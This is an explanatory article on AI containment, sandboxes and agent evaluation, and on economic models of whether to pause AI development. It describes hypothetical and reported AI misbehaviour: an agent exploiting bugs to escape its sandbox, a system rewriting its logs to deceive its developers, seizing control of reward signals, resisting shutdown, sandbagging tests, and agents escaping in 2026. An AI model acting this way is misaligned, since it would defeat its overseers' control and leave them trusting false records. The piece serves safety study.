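# Continuing AI development alongside safety research, and how AI containment works

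## The position and what containment means

AI containment means running an AI system so that it can affect or learn about the outside world only in ways its developers permit. Some researchers call it boxing or confinement. It is one part of safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Containment matters especially to people who think AI development should continue. In their view, more capable AI may bring very large benefits, so nobody needs to stop building it as long as research on safety and containment keeps pace with capability work (the research and engineering that makes AI systems able to do more).

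### The 2015 letter and its research agenda

The clearest early source for this view is *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on large-scale risks from technology, published in January 2015. The letter argues that everything civilisation has to offer comes from human intelligence, and that nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies that intelligence, though an end to disease and poverty is conceivable. Because the potential gains are so large, the letter considers it worth finding out how to get the benefits and avoid the pitfalls.

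More than 11,000 people have signed, including some who disagreed sharply about the risks. The signatories include the founders of the AI company DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had both warned that machines smarter than people could be disastrous, also signed, as did Oren Etzioni, who thought press coverage dwelt too much on the alleged dangers. A text that all of them could accept could not have committed them to much. It recommends more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", but sets no pace for that research and no point at which development should halt.

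*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a longer agenda that came with the letter and shares its title, sets out the proposed research in detail. (The agenda was written in 2015; 2016 is the date of the online copy.) Russell, Dewey and Tegmark admitted that researchers disagree widely about the chance of AI surpassing people at most cognitive work in the foreseeable future. They compared safety research to home insurance. A household buys cover because the chance of a fire is not negligible, even if it doesn't think a fire is likely, and the same reasoning is enough to justify a modest investment in safety research. The analogy seems right, but it supports only a modest investment. In 2015 they did not make the stronger demand that safety research keep pace with capability work.

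Some people called the agenda "anti-AI", a label Russell and colleagues vigorously rejected. They argued that AI would have a growing effect on society, so AI researchers had a duty to make sure the effect was good. They also believed this was possible.

The agenda sorts the technical work under four headings. Verification means proving that a system satisfies certain formal properties, or in the agenda's words, "Did I build the system right?" Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements does not also behave in unwanted ways ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means preventing unauthorised people from deliberately manipulating the system. Control means keeping meaningful human control over a running system so that its builders can fix it if they got it wrong.

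The agenda uses a robot vacuum cleaner to illustrate the difference between verification and validity, which are easy to confuse. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". If the vacuum's requirement ψ is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own bin, it will tip the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. The proof that it meets ψ could be flawless and the floor would still be dirty, because ψ should have been about the state of the floor. A verified system can also fail because one of the assumptions in φ is false.

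The agenda discusses containers briefly, under security in its long-term section. Russell and colleagues wrote that if the problems of validity and control remain unsolved, it may be useful to create "containers" for AI systems that could behave badly in less controlled surroundings. Building a container that would hold any AI system might be prohibitively hard. In that case, they suggested, developers might do better to design a system and its container in parallel, so that the strengths and weaknesses of one inform the design of the other. (For instance, if a system doesn't need a network connection, its designers can leave it out from the start.) Russell and colleagues also expected the problem to interest security researchers, who would have to defend against attacks from within a system as well as from outsiders.

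### Stopping, or going on regardless

The position has two rivals. One is to stop, at least at some point short of the most powerful systems. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the same body that ran the 2015 letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work. The statement calls for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support as well. It has over 134,000 signatures. Since the ban would cover superintelligence and leave other AI alone, a person could sign both documents without contradiction. They differ over who has to wait. Under the statement, work on superintelligence waits until scientists agree that it can be safe, whereas people who hold the 2015 position would let the work go on while researchers look for ways to make it safe. (The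 case for each is a matter of expected benefits and risks.)

The other rival position is to continue AI development without any special safety work. It has needed few defenders because it was the field's default for a long time. The 2015 letter describes AI research up to then as having focused largely on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". One argument for this position is that people can interrupt AI software like any other software, for example by cutting the power. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) reports that some commentators take comfort from this. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.) The paper accepts that this was true of the software of the time, but says it is a mistake to assume that this will always be enough, because an AI system that understood its situation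 could find ways to avoid being interrupted.

By 2026 supporters of the 2015 position had made its proviso explicit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) is a research agenda that came out of a conference in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, and Russell and Tegmark sat on the steering committee. The organisers wanted to drive investment in safety research so that it "keeps pace with capabilities advancement", but the agenda reports that investments in AI capabilities "continue to outpace safety efforts".

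So the proviso does not currently hold, by its own supporters' account. A person who takes it seriously can ask for more safety research or for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability work, without a general halt, so that safeguards can keep up. More research may not be enough. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that developers were not using what researchers had already found.

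### Containment and alignment

Containment limits what an AI system can reach without changing its propensities. People often mention it together with alignment, but alignment researchers instead try to make the system pursue the right things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its abilities in ways that fit what people intend and value.

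Containers are useful because developers usually do not know whether a system is aligned. They would have little reason to contain a system they knew was aligned, and they could choose not to run one they knew was misaligned (pursuing aims, or using means, that they did not intend). According to Casper and Mindermann, current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Developers therefore have to run systems they do not fully understand in order to understand them better. Babcock and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that this is awkward, since a test that would show whether a system is safe to test may itself be unsafe.

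Their example is an AI system trained to get the highest possible score at *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already used bugs in the game to skip levels and even to run their own code. A capable enough system would find such bugs too, and would have no reason to treat them differently from running and jumping. Suppose it then found a flaw in the software underneath the game, and exploiting it raised the score further. It would now be running code on a real server, possibly one with an internet connection. This hypothetical case illustrates how a system could get past weak boundaries in a computer without malice, simply by doing what its developers trained it to do.

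In the same paper, Babcock and colleagues divided containment into two parts, preventing the system from tampering with its environment without authorisation and keeping developers' observations of the system trustworthy during testing. The second part is easy to forget because the word "containment" suggests walls. But a system that could rewrite its own logs would defeat its container without touching the internet, because its developers would be making decisions based on false records.

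Some people have thought that containment can do very little in the long run. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called intelligence "inherently impossible to control", and the writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) quote both in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. They agree that containment is "not a long-term solution", but see it as a tool that lets developers test AI systems while working on more robust properties, including value learning and corrigibility. Value learning means programming a system to learn what people value and to further it. Corrigibility means programming a system to help its creators find and fix its faults, or at least not to resist them. A system with both properties would not need a container, but experience with software suggests that developers are very unlikely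 to get them right on the first try.

This closely fits the 2015 agenda by Russell and colleagues, which put value learning under validity and corrigibility under control. Containers would be useful if work on those two problems failed. Containment is therefore a fallback while alignment is unfinished, and nobody knows how long that will be.

### Models, agents and sandboxes

A model is the trained program at the centre of an AI system, and frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. By itself, a model only turns inputs into outputs. Developers make it an agent by adding software, called a scaffold or harness, that carries out its outputs as actions and returns the results, so the model can work towards a goal over many steps. An agent may create files, do things on the web or hand tasks to other agents, often with little or no human oversight.

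An evaluation tests what a model can do or what it tends to do. These can differ, since a model may be able to break into a computer but never do so unless a user asks.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks, software scores its attempts, and the training process adjusts the model towards behaviour that scored well. An agent takes real actions on a computer during training, so its developers need to contain it then as well as during tests. The behaviour that earns a high score may also differ from what the developers wanted the score to measure. Russell and colleagues warned in 2015 that sophisticated agents were likely to try to manipulate or seize control of their reward signals.

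A sandbox is an isolated software environment in which a program or agent runs. In computer security, its purpose is to restrict what an untrusted program can do. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) notes that AI researchers also use the word for simulators and supervised trials, whose purpose is to produce evidence about a system. An environment can be good at one of these jobs and bad at the other. Programmers use "container" for one lightweight kind of sandbox, such as those made with Docker. In writing about AI containment, the word means the whole arrangement of hardware, software and rules that confines the AI, which usually includes a sandbox.

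### What an agent does during a test

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the example of testing whether an agent can fix a login program that accepts blank passwords. Developers write a task, which consists of instructions and a criterion for success. They prepare a sandbox containing the program's files and some tools, and the harness passes the instructions to the model.

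From there the test is a loop. The model produces text, which may include a command, for instance to open a file. The harness picks out the command, runs it in the sandbox and adds the printed output to the model's next input. This repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit. In *scBench* (2026), a test of agents on data about gene activity in single cells, the limits are 100 steps, five minutes per command and a default of ten minutes for the whole task. The agent can read and write files only inside its own workspace, and the harness keeps a complete record of the run.

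Developers then grade the agent's work. Anthropic separates the transcript, the record of everything the agent did, from the outcome, the state of the sandbox at the end. An agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. For the login program, the grading software would try to log in with a blank password and check that the attempt fails. Since a model's outputs vary from run to run, developers repeat the task several times. *AgBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI on personal devices, resets the environment before every run so that no run starts with changes left by an earlier one.

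A sandbox may isolate only the agent's actions, not the model itself. In *AgBench*, the agent's commands run inside a Docker container, while the model runs on a shared local service or on a cloud company's computers. Even in an ordinary test like this, isolation is a matter of degree, because information has to travel between the model and the sandbox at every step, and tasks that run at the same time share processors, memory and storage even though their environments are separate.

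Singh and colleagues have a notation for all this that helps in checking whether anything is missing. They write a sandbox as

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

In the login test, U, the system under test, is the agent. E, the environment, is the files and tools, and B is the boundary around them. C covers the inputs that the testers can vary, M is the monitoring, and I is the means of intervening, such as a time limit that ends the run. A is the evidence left afterwards, including the transcript. R is the residual risk, meaning whatever could still go wrong despite the rest. A test with a strong boundary but poor monitoring might hold an agent securely and leave its developers with little idea of what it had tried to do.

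Agents also find solutions that a task's designers did not foresee. In a flight-booking test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer. That loophole was within the task, but an agent can also find an unforeseen way out of its sandbox and reach something its developers did not permit. This is an escape, and several agents escaped in 2026.

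## Should AI development go on?

Whether AI development should continue depends on three quantities that nobody knows well: how much good advanced AI would do, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and how much waiting would reduce that likelihood. Economists and philosophers have combined them in formal models. Most of the inputs are guesses, so a government could not take its policy directly from the results, but the models show which guesses affect the results most.

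### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones built one of the simplest of these models. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, five times the rate at which the United States has grown for the past 150 years. Each year of using it also carries a small chance of human extinction. Society decides how many years, T, to let it run. If g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly chance of extinction, consumption per person rises from c₀ to

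c = c₀e^(gT)

and the chance that anyone is left to consume it falls to e^(−δT). Another year of AI is worth having as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of American life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, so v is now about 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, another year of AI costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and brings in 10%, which is a good bargain. If the risk is 2%, it costs 12%, and society should never switch the AI on.

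Suppose the risk is 1%. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable to them relative to extra consumption, so v rises, and society should stop the AI when v reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as they do today, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, after four and a half years and a 4% chance of extinction. A γ of 3 roughly halves these figures.

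Jones says that the 1% and 2% are "completely made up". With γ at 1, doubling the figure from 1% to 2% changes the result from running AI for 40 years to a complete ban. People who agree about how useful AI would be can therefore disagree about whether to build it at all.

A second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Society either adopts the AI, in which case there is some chance that everyone dies at once, or does without it for good. Jones asks how large a chance society should accept, and how the answer changes if AI also lengthens lives:

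| What AI brings if it goes well | Acceptable risk, γ = 2 | Acceptable risk, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption, immediately | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk a great deal, while limitless wealth hardly raises it because wellbeing has a ceiling. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and people in the model die at a rate of 1% a year, so future wellbeing effectively loses 2% of its value annually. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more, so it is rational to accept a 25% chance of losing everything. The extra consumption accounts for the last few percentage points.

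On these assumptions, the argument for taking large risks is almost entirely medical. It also requires a huge medical advance, since halving the death rate in the model extends life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The evidence available in 2026 is only indirect, because it shows gains in AI capability, and the fall in the death rate is still a forecast. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reports in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies, though they could hardly program at all four years earlier, and that they have made similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. He has a commercial interest in the technology, but he calls for binding regulation of it in the same essay. He expects AI's biggest humanitarian benefits to come from biomedicine, but admits that nobody knows exactly how. A drug candidate typically takes seven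 or eight years to pass through the American or European regulator, and he thinks AI will overload the system unless governments reform it.

Jones leaves out safety research but acknowledges that waiting may be best if such research can lower the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds this possibility, and in the results from its corrected code, a pause is best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same odds either way. Many people feel that extinction would be worse, and anyone who agrees should accept less risk than the table allows.

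### Waiting for a safer launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom mostly favours building superintelligence soon, despite his earlier warnings. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the more usual comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He counts only the interests of people alive now.

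His first model is very simple. The average person has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence at once, with a chance x of killing everyone, therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would drop to 33%.

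These are statements about averages. A launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone passes the first test, but hardly anyone would agree to it. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and in some of his later models each extra year of life counts for less than the one before.

Those later models also allow society to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let P be the chance that a launch kills everyone, m₀ the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the much lower rate after it. It follows from Bostrom's assumptions that waiting is worthwhile as long as

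yearly fall in P > m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

The right-hand side is roughly the share of people who would have survived the launch but die while waiting for it. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, or 1/40, because the average person has 40 years left. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, society should wait about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Under the formula, the launch should come in both cases once the risk has fallen to about 19%.

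Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk is soon low, and so does very slow progress because waiting achieves little. In the basic model, if there is no progress at all, it is best to launch immediately at a 95% risk and never to launch at 99%. Such extreme results depend on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one next year. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3% annually in the same model, it is best never to launch if the risk is 50% or more.

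Bostrom also considers a schedule in which safety progress is fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, since researchers can then study the real thing. This favours moving quickly up to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment. (Whether safety work really does go faster that late is a separate question.)

In Bostrom's models, people who are old, ill or poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about income. Poor people gain more from extra consumption, so it may make sense for them to take a gamble that would be foolish for a rich person.

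### What a year's delay costs

The following illustration uses simpler numbers. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die every year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose that AI would end all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. A year's delay then costs 0.75% of the people now living. It benefits them as a group only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. (The exact figure is slightly lower if the chance of catastrophe is already large, because some of those who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

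This figure is less than a third of Bostrom's 2.5%. A constant death rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but it assumes too many early deaths. Most people alive today are fairly young, and very few of them will die next year. Bostrom's models therefore overstate how many people would die during a short delay. For a starting risk of 20%, replacing 2.5% with 0.75% in his formula and keeping everything else the same lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, Bostrom's advice to keep delays short depends heavily on the simplifying assumption of a constant 2.5% death rate.

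The threshold moves when the assumptions do:

| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would end all ordinary deaths | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent half of them | about 0.4 points |
| AI would give each person ten more years | about 0.15 points |
| AI would end all ordinary deaths, but a catastrophe would also prevent ten future lives for each person alive | about 0.07 points |

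In the third row, a person who dies during the delay loses ten years, while the average person loses 50 in a catastrophe (the 40 they had left plus the extra ten). Slow drug approval does not change the threshold much. If cures need eight years to reach patients, a year's delay in AI still makes them arrive a year later, and the additional deaths fall near the end of the wait.

The last row's figure of ten future lives for each person is very modest. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that humanity might spread through space and eventually support far more than 10²³ lives, which is over ten trillion for each person alive today. On that view, the threshold is practically zero, and almost any reduction in the risk of extinction would justify even a very long delay. Bostrom has thus made both the best-known argument for patience and a leading argument for haste, and they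 differ mainly in whose lives he counts.

Jones's model seems to contradict this. When Jones gives the future more weight and AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 91%. But in that model society must adopt AI now or never, so rejecting it deprives every later generation of longer lives. If AI could arrive later, a delay would deprive people of those longer lives only while it lasted. Concern for future generations is a reason to delay AI, but also a reason not to give it up forever.

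One essay, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, disputes the use of astronomical numbers of future lives. It argues that if AI systems killed everyone, they would presumably build a civilisation of their own, so intelligent life would still spread through space and only the eight billion people now alive would have lost anything. This reply works only if a civilisation of machines is about as valuable as one of human descendants, and many people don't think it is. The essay also objects that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. That is a good general rule, but extinction is one of the few events that would certainly still matter that far ahead.

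### If the risk is very small

Some people think the risk is too small to justify any delay. Yann LeCun, who had signed the 2015 letter, put it below 1% in a 2023 post cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites others who call the danger an illusion, or a distraction from the harm AI already does.

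If LeCun is right, and only people now alive count, the case for waiting is weak. A year's delay that eliminated a 1% risk would save 80 million lives on average, but about 62 million people would die in the meantime. A delay that removed only half of the risk would do more harm than good. If the medical benefits were smaller, or if future generations counted to some extent, even a 1% risk would justify a delay.

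*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that the risk is very low because AI will become safer the way aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia did, as many people use it and engineers fix what goes wrong. It also notes that AI models have become better at doing what users want, and finds no evidence that their good behaviour is a deception. The comparison with earlier technologies is reassuring about most faults, but not about one that kills everyone the first time it occurs, because nobody would survive to investigate and fix it.

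The essay accepts a year's delay if it would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that would cut it by one. This fits the illustration above, where a year's delay must cut the risk by at least 0.75 points to be worthwhile, and a decade's by about 7.5. Advocates of a pause could use the same arithmetic. Their main disagreement is with the author's view that delay hardly lowers the risk.

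Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, which Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls the one number that all proposals for slowing AI depend on. In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A plan that allows a year's delay and spends the spare computing power on safety research lowers this to 8%, if the research is productive enough. The scenario is based on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not on measurements. Estimates of how much a year's delay would reduce the risk range from almost nothing to 67 percentage points, so it makes little difference whether the threshold is 0.75 points or 0.07.

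### The case for stopping

People who want to stop AI development think the risk is large. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), sets out their argument. More resources help with almost any goal, and a system cannot pursue its goal after somebody has switched it off. A capable AI system would therefore tend to acquire resources and protect itself, whatever its developers had asked it to do. It could endanger people without hating them if it were indifferent to their survival. Giving it better goals is also difficult. For example, a machine told to satisfy people's preferences might alter their brains so that they wanted only things that were easy to supply.

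Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what a superintelligent one would end up wanting. They think disaster is almost certain. In Bostrom's summary, they propose that nations enforce a worldwide treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although Yudkowsky and Soares seem to accept that people might build superintelligence eventually.

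A person can favour stopping without being nearly so sure. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, going ahead causes 800 million deaths on average, as many as ordinary causes do in about 13 years. A society that waits can also change its mind the following year, whereas extinction is permanent. Developers also have no test for whether they are about to make the fatal mistake. As Casper and Mindermann acknowledged, current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

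In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom also raises the issue of consent against Bostrom. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone on Earth. Haggstrom wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a step. He adds that Bostrom's models count little except people's own length and quality of life. Most people also care about their descendants, and he thinks they would be astonished if someone offered them a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% chance of universal death.

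Bostrom says that his analysis supports no particular policy and leaves out important considerations. Haggstrom finds this evasive, because Bostrom chose which half of the question to publish first. The objection about consent seems stronger the larger the risk is. It is weaker as an argument for a permanent ban, because someone dying of a disease that AI might have cured has not consented to the ban either.

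Proposals to stop have become more detailed over time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The laboratories continued. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a narrower ban that covers only superintelligence but has no fixed end. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, signed the statement.

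In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, describes penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff, endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

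The bill's definition of superintelligence covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. That is a far lower bar than exceeding human performance at everything, and it might cover systems that companies already sell. Anyone drafting a ban will struggle to stop developers from building systems just short of superintelligence without also forbidding useful products that pose no risk of extinction.

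### Rival developers

The usual reply is that if only the careful developers stop, the careless ones will take the lead. Amodei writes that a nation even three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The gap might also widen very fast. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* explains that the first laboratory whose AI systems can improve themselves could go from one year ahead to the equivalent of many years ahead.

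The delay calculation above assumed a single decision-maker. A country that stops alone while its rivals continue bears most of the harm of delay and gets much less of the benefit. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Catching up would take longer than the lead itself, presumably because the leader's own models speed up its research. After that year, the risk depends on how careful the rival is. A unilateral halt of five years would therefore delay superintelligence by about one year, and the country that cared enough to stop would then have little influence over how it was developed.

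This is a good argument against one side stopping alone. Its advocates often use it against any halt, where it is much weaker. It assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will control it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the winner of the race dies along with the loser, so neither side has a reason to want to win. The United States and China would then both be better off with a joint halt, provided each could verify that the other had stopped.

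Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies extinction risk, thinks the two countries could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. People now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI might be dangerous. If progress is gradual, they will later be able to look at what existing systems do, and an agreement that seems unrealistic today may become easier to reach. This is plausible, but it depends on warnings that are frightening enough to change policy and come early enough to help. Ord also thinks an immediate deal on self-improving AI may be harder to get.

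Others doubt that any halt could last. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* reports that the economist Tyler Cowen and many others think the incentives to build such systems are too strong for anyone to prevent it for long. The post's own estimate of the chance of an indefinite halt is between 1% and 10%, if the technology is not especially difficult and civilisation does not destroy itself first. A shared interest in survival does not guarantee restraint either. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that humanity as a whole can rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more, because they care little about future generations.

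Frontier models need very large numbers of specialised chips, which makes restrictions on their development easier to enforce. Gan cites research suggesting that governments can detect and monitor computing power on this scale. Amodei credits American export controls on chips with much of the country's lead over China and wants to tighten them. The Sanders–Casar bill would use such controls to discourage other countries from building superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that their biggest data centres were idle.

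Algorithms are much harder to inspect. If researchers kept improving them during a pause, whoever resumed training afterwards could make a sudden leap, which might be more dangerous than steady progress. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban this research as well. But governments would then have to police what scientists study and publish, possibly for decades. Bostrom fears that a control apparatus strong enough to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. He lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt their armed forces, and so move the work to places with less oversight and more interest in weapons. A pause that came too early might look pointless and leave people unwilling to try again. A temporary pause might become a permanent ban, and the benefits of AI would never arrive.

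Together, these problems make a short, verified halt by a few leading developers much easier to defend than a worldwide ban without an end date, though none of them is a reason to go as fast as possible. Even without an agreement, the leading developer could pause and use its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it would be short. He writes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. The safety gained in that time would depend on how far the research had already progressed.

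## Why safety research should run at the same time

In 2017, when artificial general intelligence seemed far off, Babcock and colleagues made the case for already working on containment in the "Why Now" section of their containment guidelines. They argued that such AI might arrive sooner than people expected, that secure systems take a long time to develop, and that there might be no second chance after a dangerous system escaped.

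Some technologies have arrived sooner than experts expected. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and in 1896 Lord Kelvin had no faith in any kind of flight except ballooning. Forecasters have also expected technologies too soon. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Starting safety research too late is the worse mistake, because nothing will be ready when people need it, whereas starting too early wastes some of the researchers' time.

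### Outside review takes years

Security engineers have a saying, Schneier's Law, that "anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break." If designers find no flaws in their own system, that is therefore only weak evidence that it has none. Many independent experts need to attack the system, and it then needs to be repaired and attacked again. Babcock and colleagues called this the main reason to start the research while advanced AI might still be decades away.

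A search of a public database of software flaws found that every leading sandboxing product checked had had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years, and the rate of new discoveries suggested there were many more. Programmers can fix some flaws in an afternoon, but others require a redesign, and researchers have to find those early enough to influence the next generation of software.

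This argument is strongest for things that change slowly, such as operating systems and sandboxes. It is weaker for safeguards that depend on how a particular AI system works, because researchers may guess wrong about what they will have to contain. Babcock and colleagues were mainly thinking of a system being tested in a laboratory, where developers could physically disconnect it from the internet. Many agents now do useful work online. Flaws in sandboxing software are just as important for these agents, but a safeguard that relied on disconnection would be of little use.

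AI has also changed how long review takes. According to Casper and Mindermann, new models have abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Reviewers who once needed years to search a program may soon need weeks. Faster searching shortens only part of the process, because somebody still has to write the repairs and get people to install them. Until then, an unrepaired flaw is more dangerous because attackers can use similar models to find it.

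### Failures that nobody can undo

Babcock and colleagues wrote that many predicted scenarios "do not allow second chances", because a hostile or badly faulty AI could do immense damage once it got out. This is true of a system that could kill everyone, but not of AI failures in general. After several agents escaped in 2026, their developers investigated and made changes.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a less speculative example of an irreversible step. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can keep a copy, and nobody can recall it. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. They report that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk that people will misuse their models to make biological weapons, and that other developers are about to release similarly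 capable models with open weights.

If researchers waited until a frontier model showed a dangerous ability, they would have between three months and a year to develop safeguards before people could download a model with the same ability. Some safeguards have to be ready even earlier. Casper and Mindermann describe careful filtering of the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model. Developers have to filter the data before training, so the filters have to exist before anyone knows what the model can do.

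### Learning from capable models

Some dangers appear only in capable models, which is a reason to do some safety research after those models exist. Models have recently begun to show evaluation awareness, meaning they can tell when someone is testing them. Such a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or behave well only during tests. Researchers could imagine this in 2017 but had no model in which to measure it. A field that insisted on finishing its safety research before building capable systems would have lacked this evidence.

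How much safety research can wait depends on how quickly AI improves once it becomes dangerous. Babcock and colleagues distinguished a "soft takeoff" from a "hard takeoff". In a soft takeoff, capabilities grow gradually, and researchers can learn about each system by experimenting with it. In a hard takeoff, AI systems become as good at AI research as their developers, and each improvement helps them find the next one, so capabilities grow very fast. Starting safety research late would be harmful but perhaps tolerable in a soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff, there might be hardly any time between the first system worth studying and one that nobody could control.

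Even in a soft takeoff, researchers will need containers for their experiments, so containment has to come before much of the other safety research.

Developing ways to check AI's safety research is a particularly good use of human researchers' time now, because they need to be able to recognise good work before they hand the research over. Some people would leave most of the work to AI. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, and if such systems become fast and cheap, a year of human work today might save only days of machine work later. But the results would be difficult to check. Casper and Mindermann note that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to understand and verify this arrangement.

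### Safeguards that people will use

A developer in a hurry is more likely to use a safeguard that already exists and takes little effort to adopt. Babcock and colleagues worried about producing a container that was secure but unusable. Worse, it might be usable only up to a point, after which a researcher would break something important to security to get around a limitation. They expected this to happen if the container did not work with the researchers' usual tools or was too tedious to set up. They recommended that container developers work with AI researchers from the start, find out which tools they use, and give them prototypes to try. This is not difficult, but it takes time that a company about to launch a product may not have.

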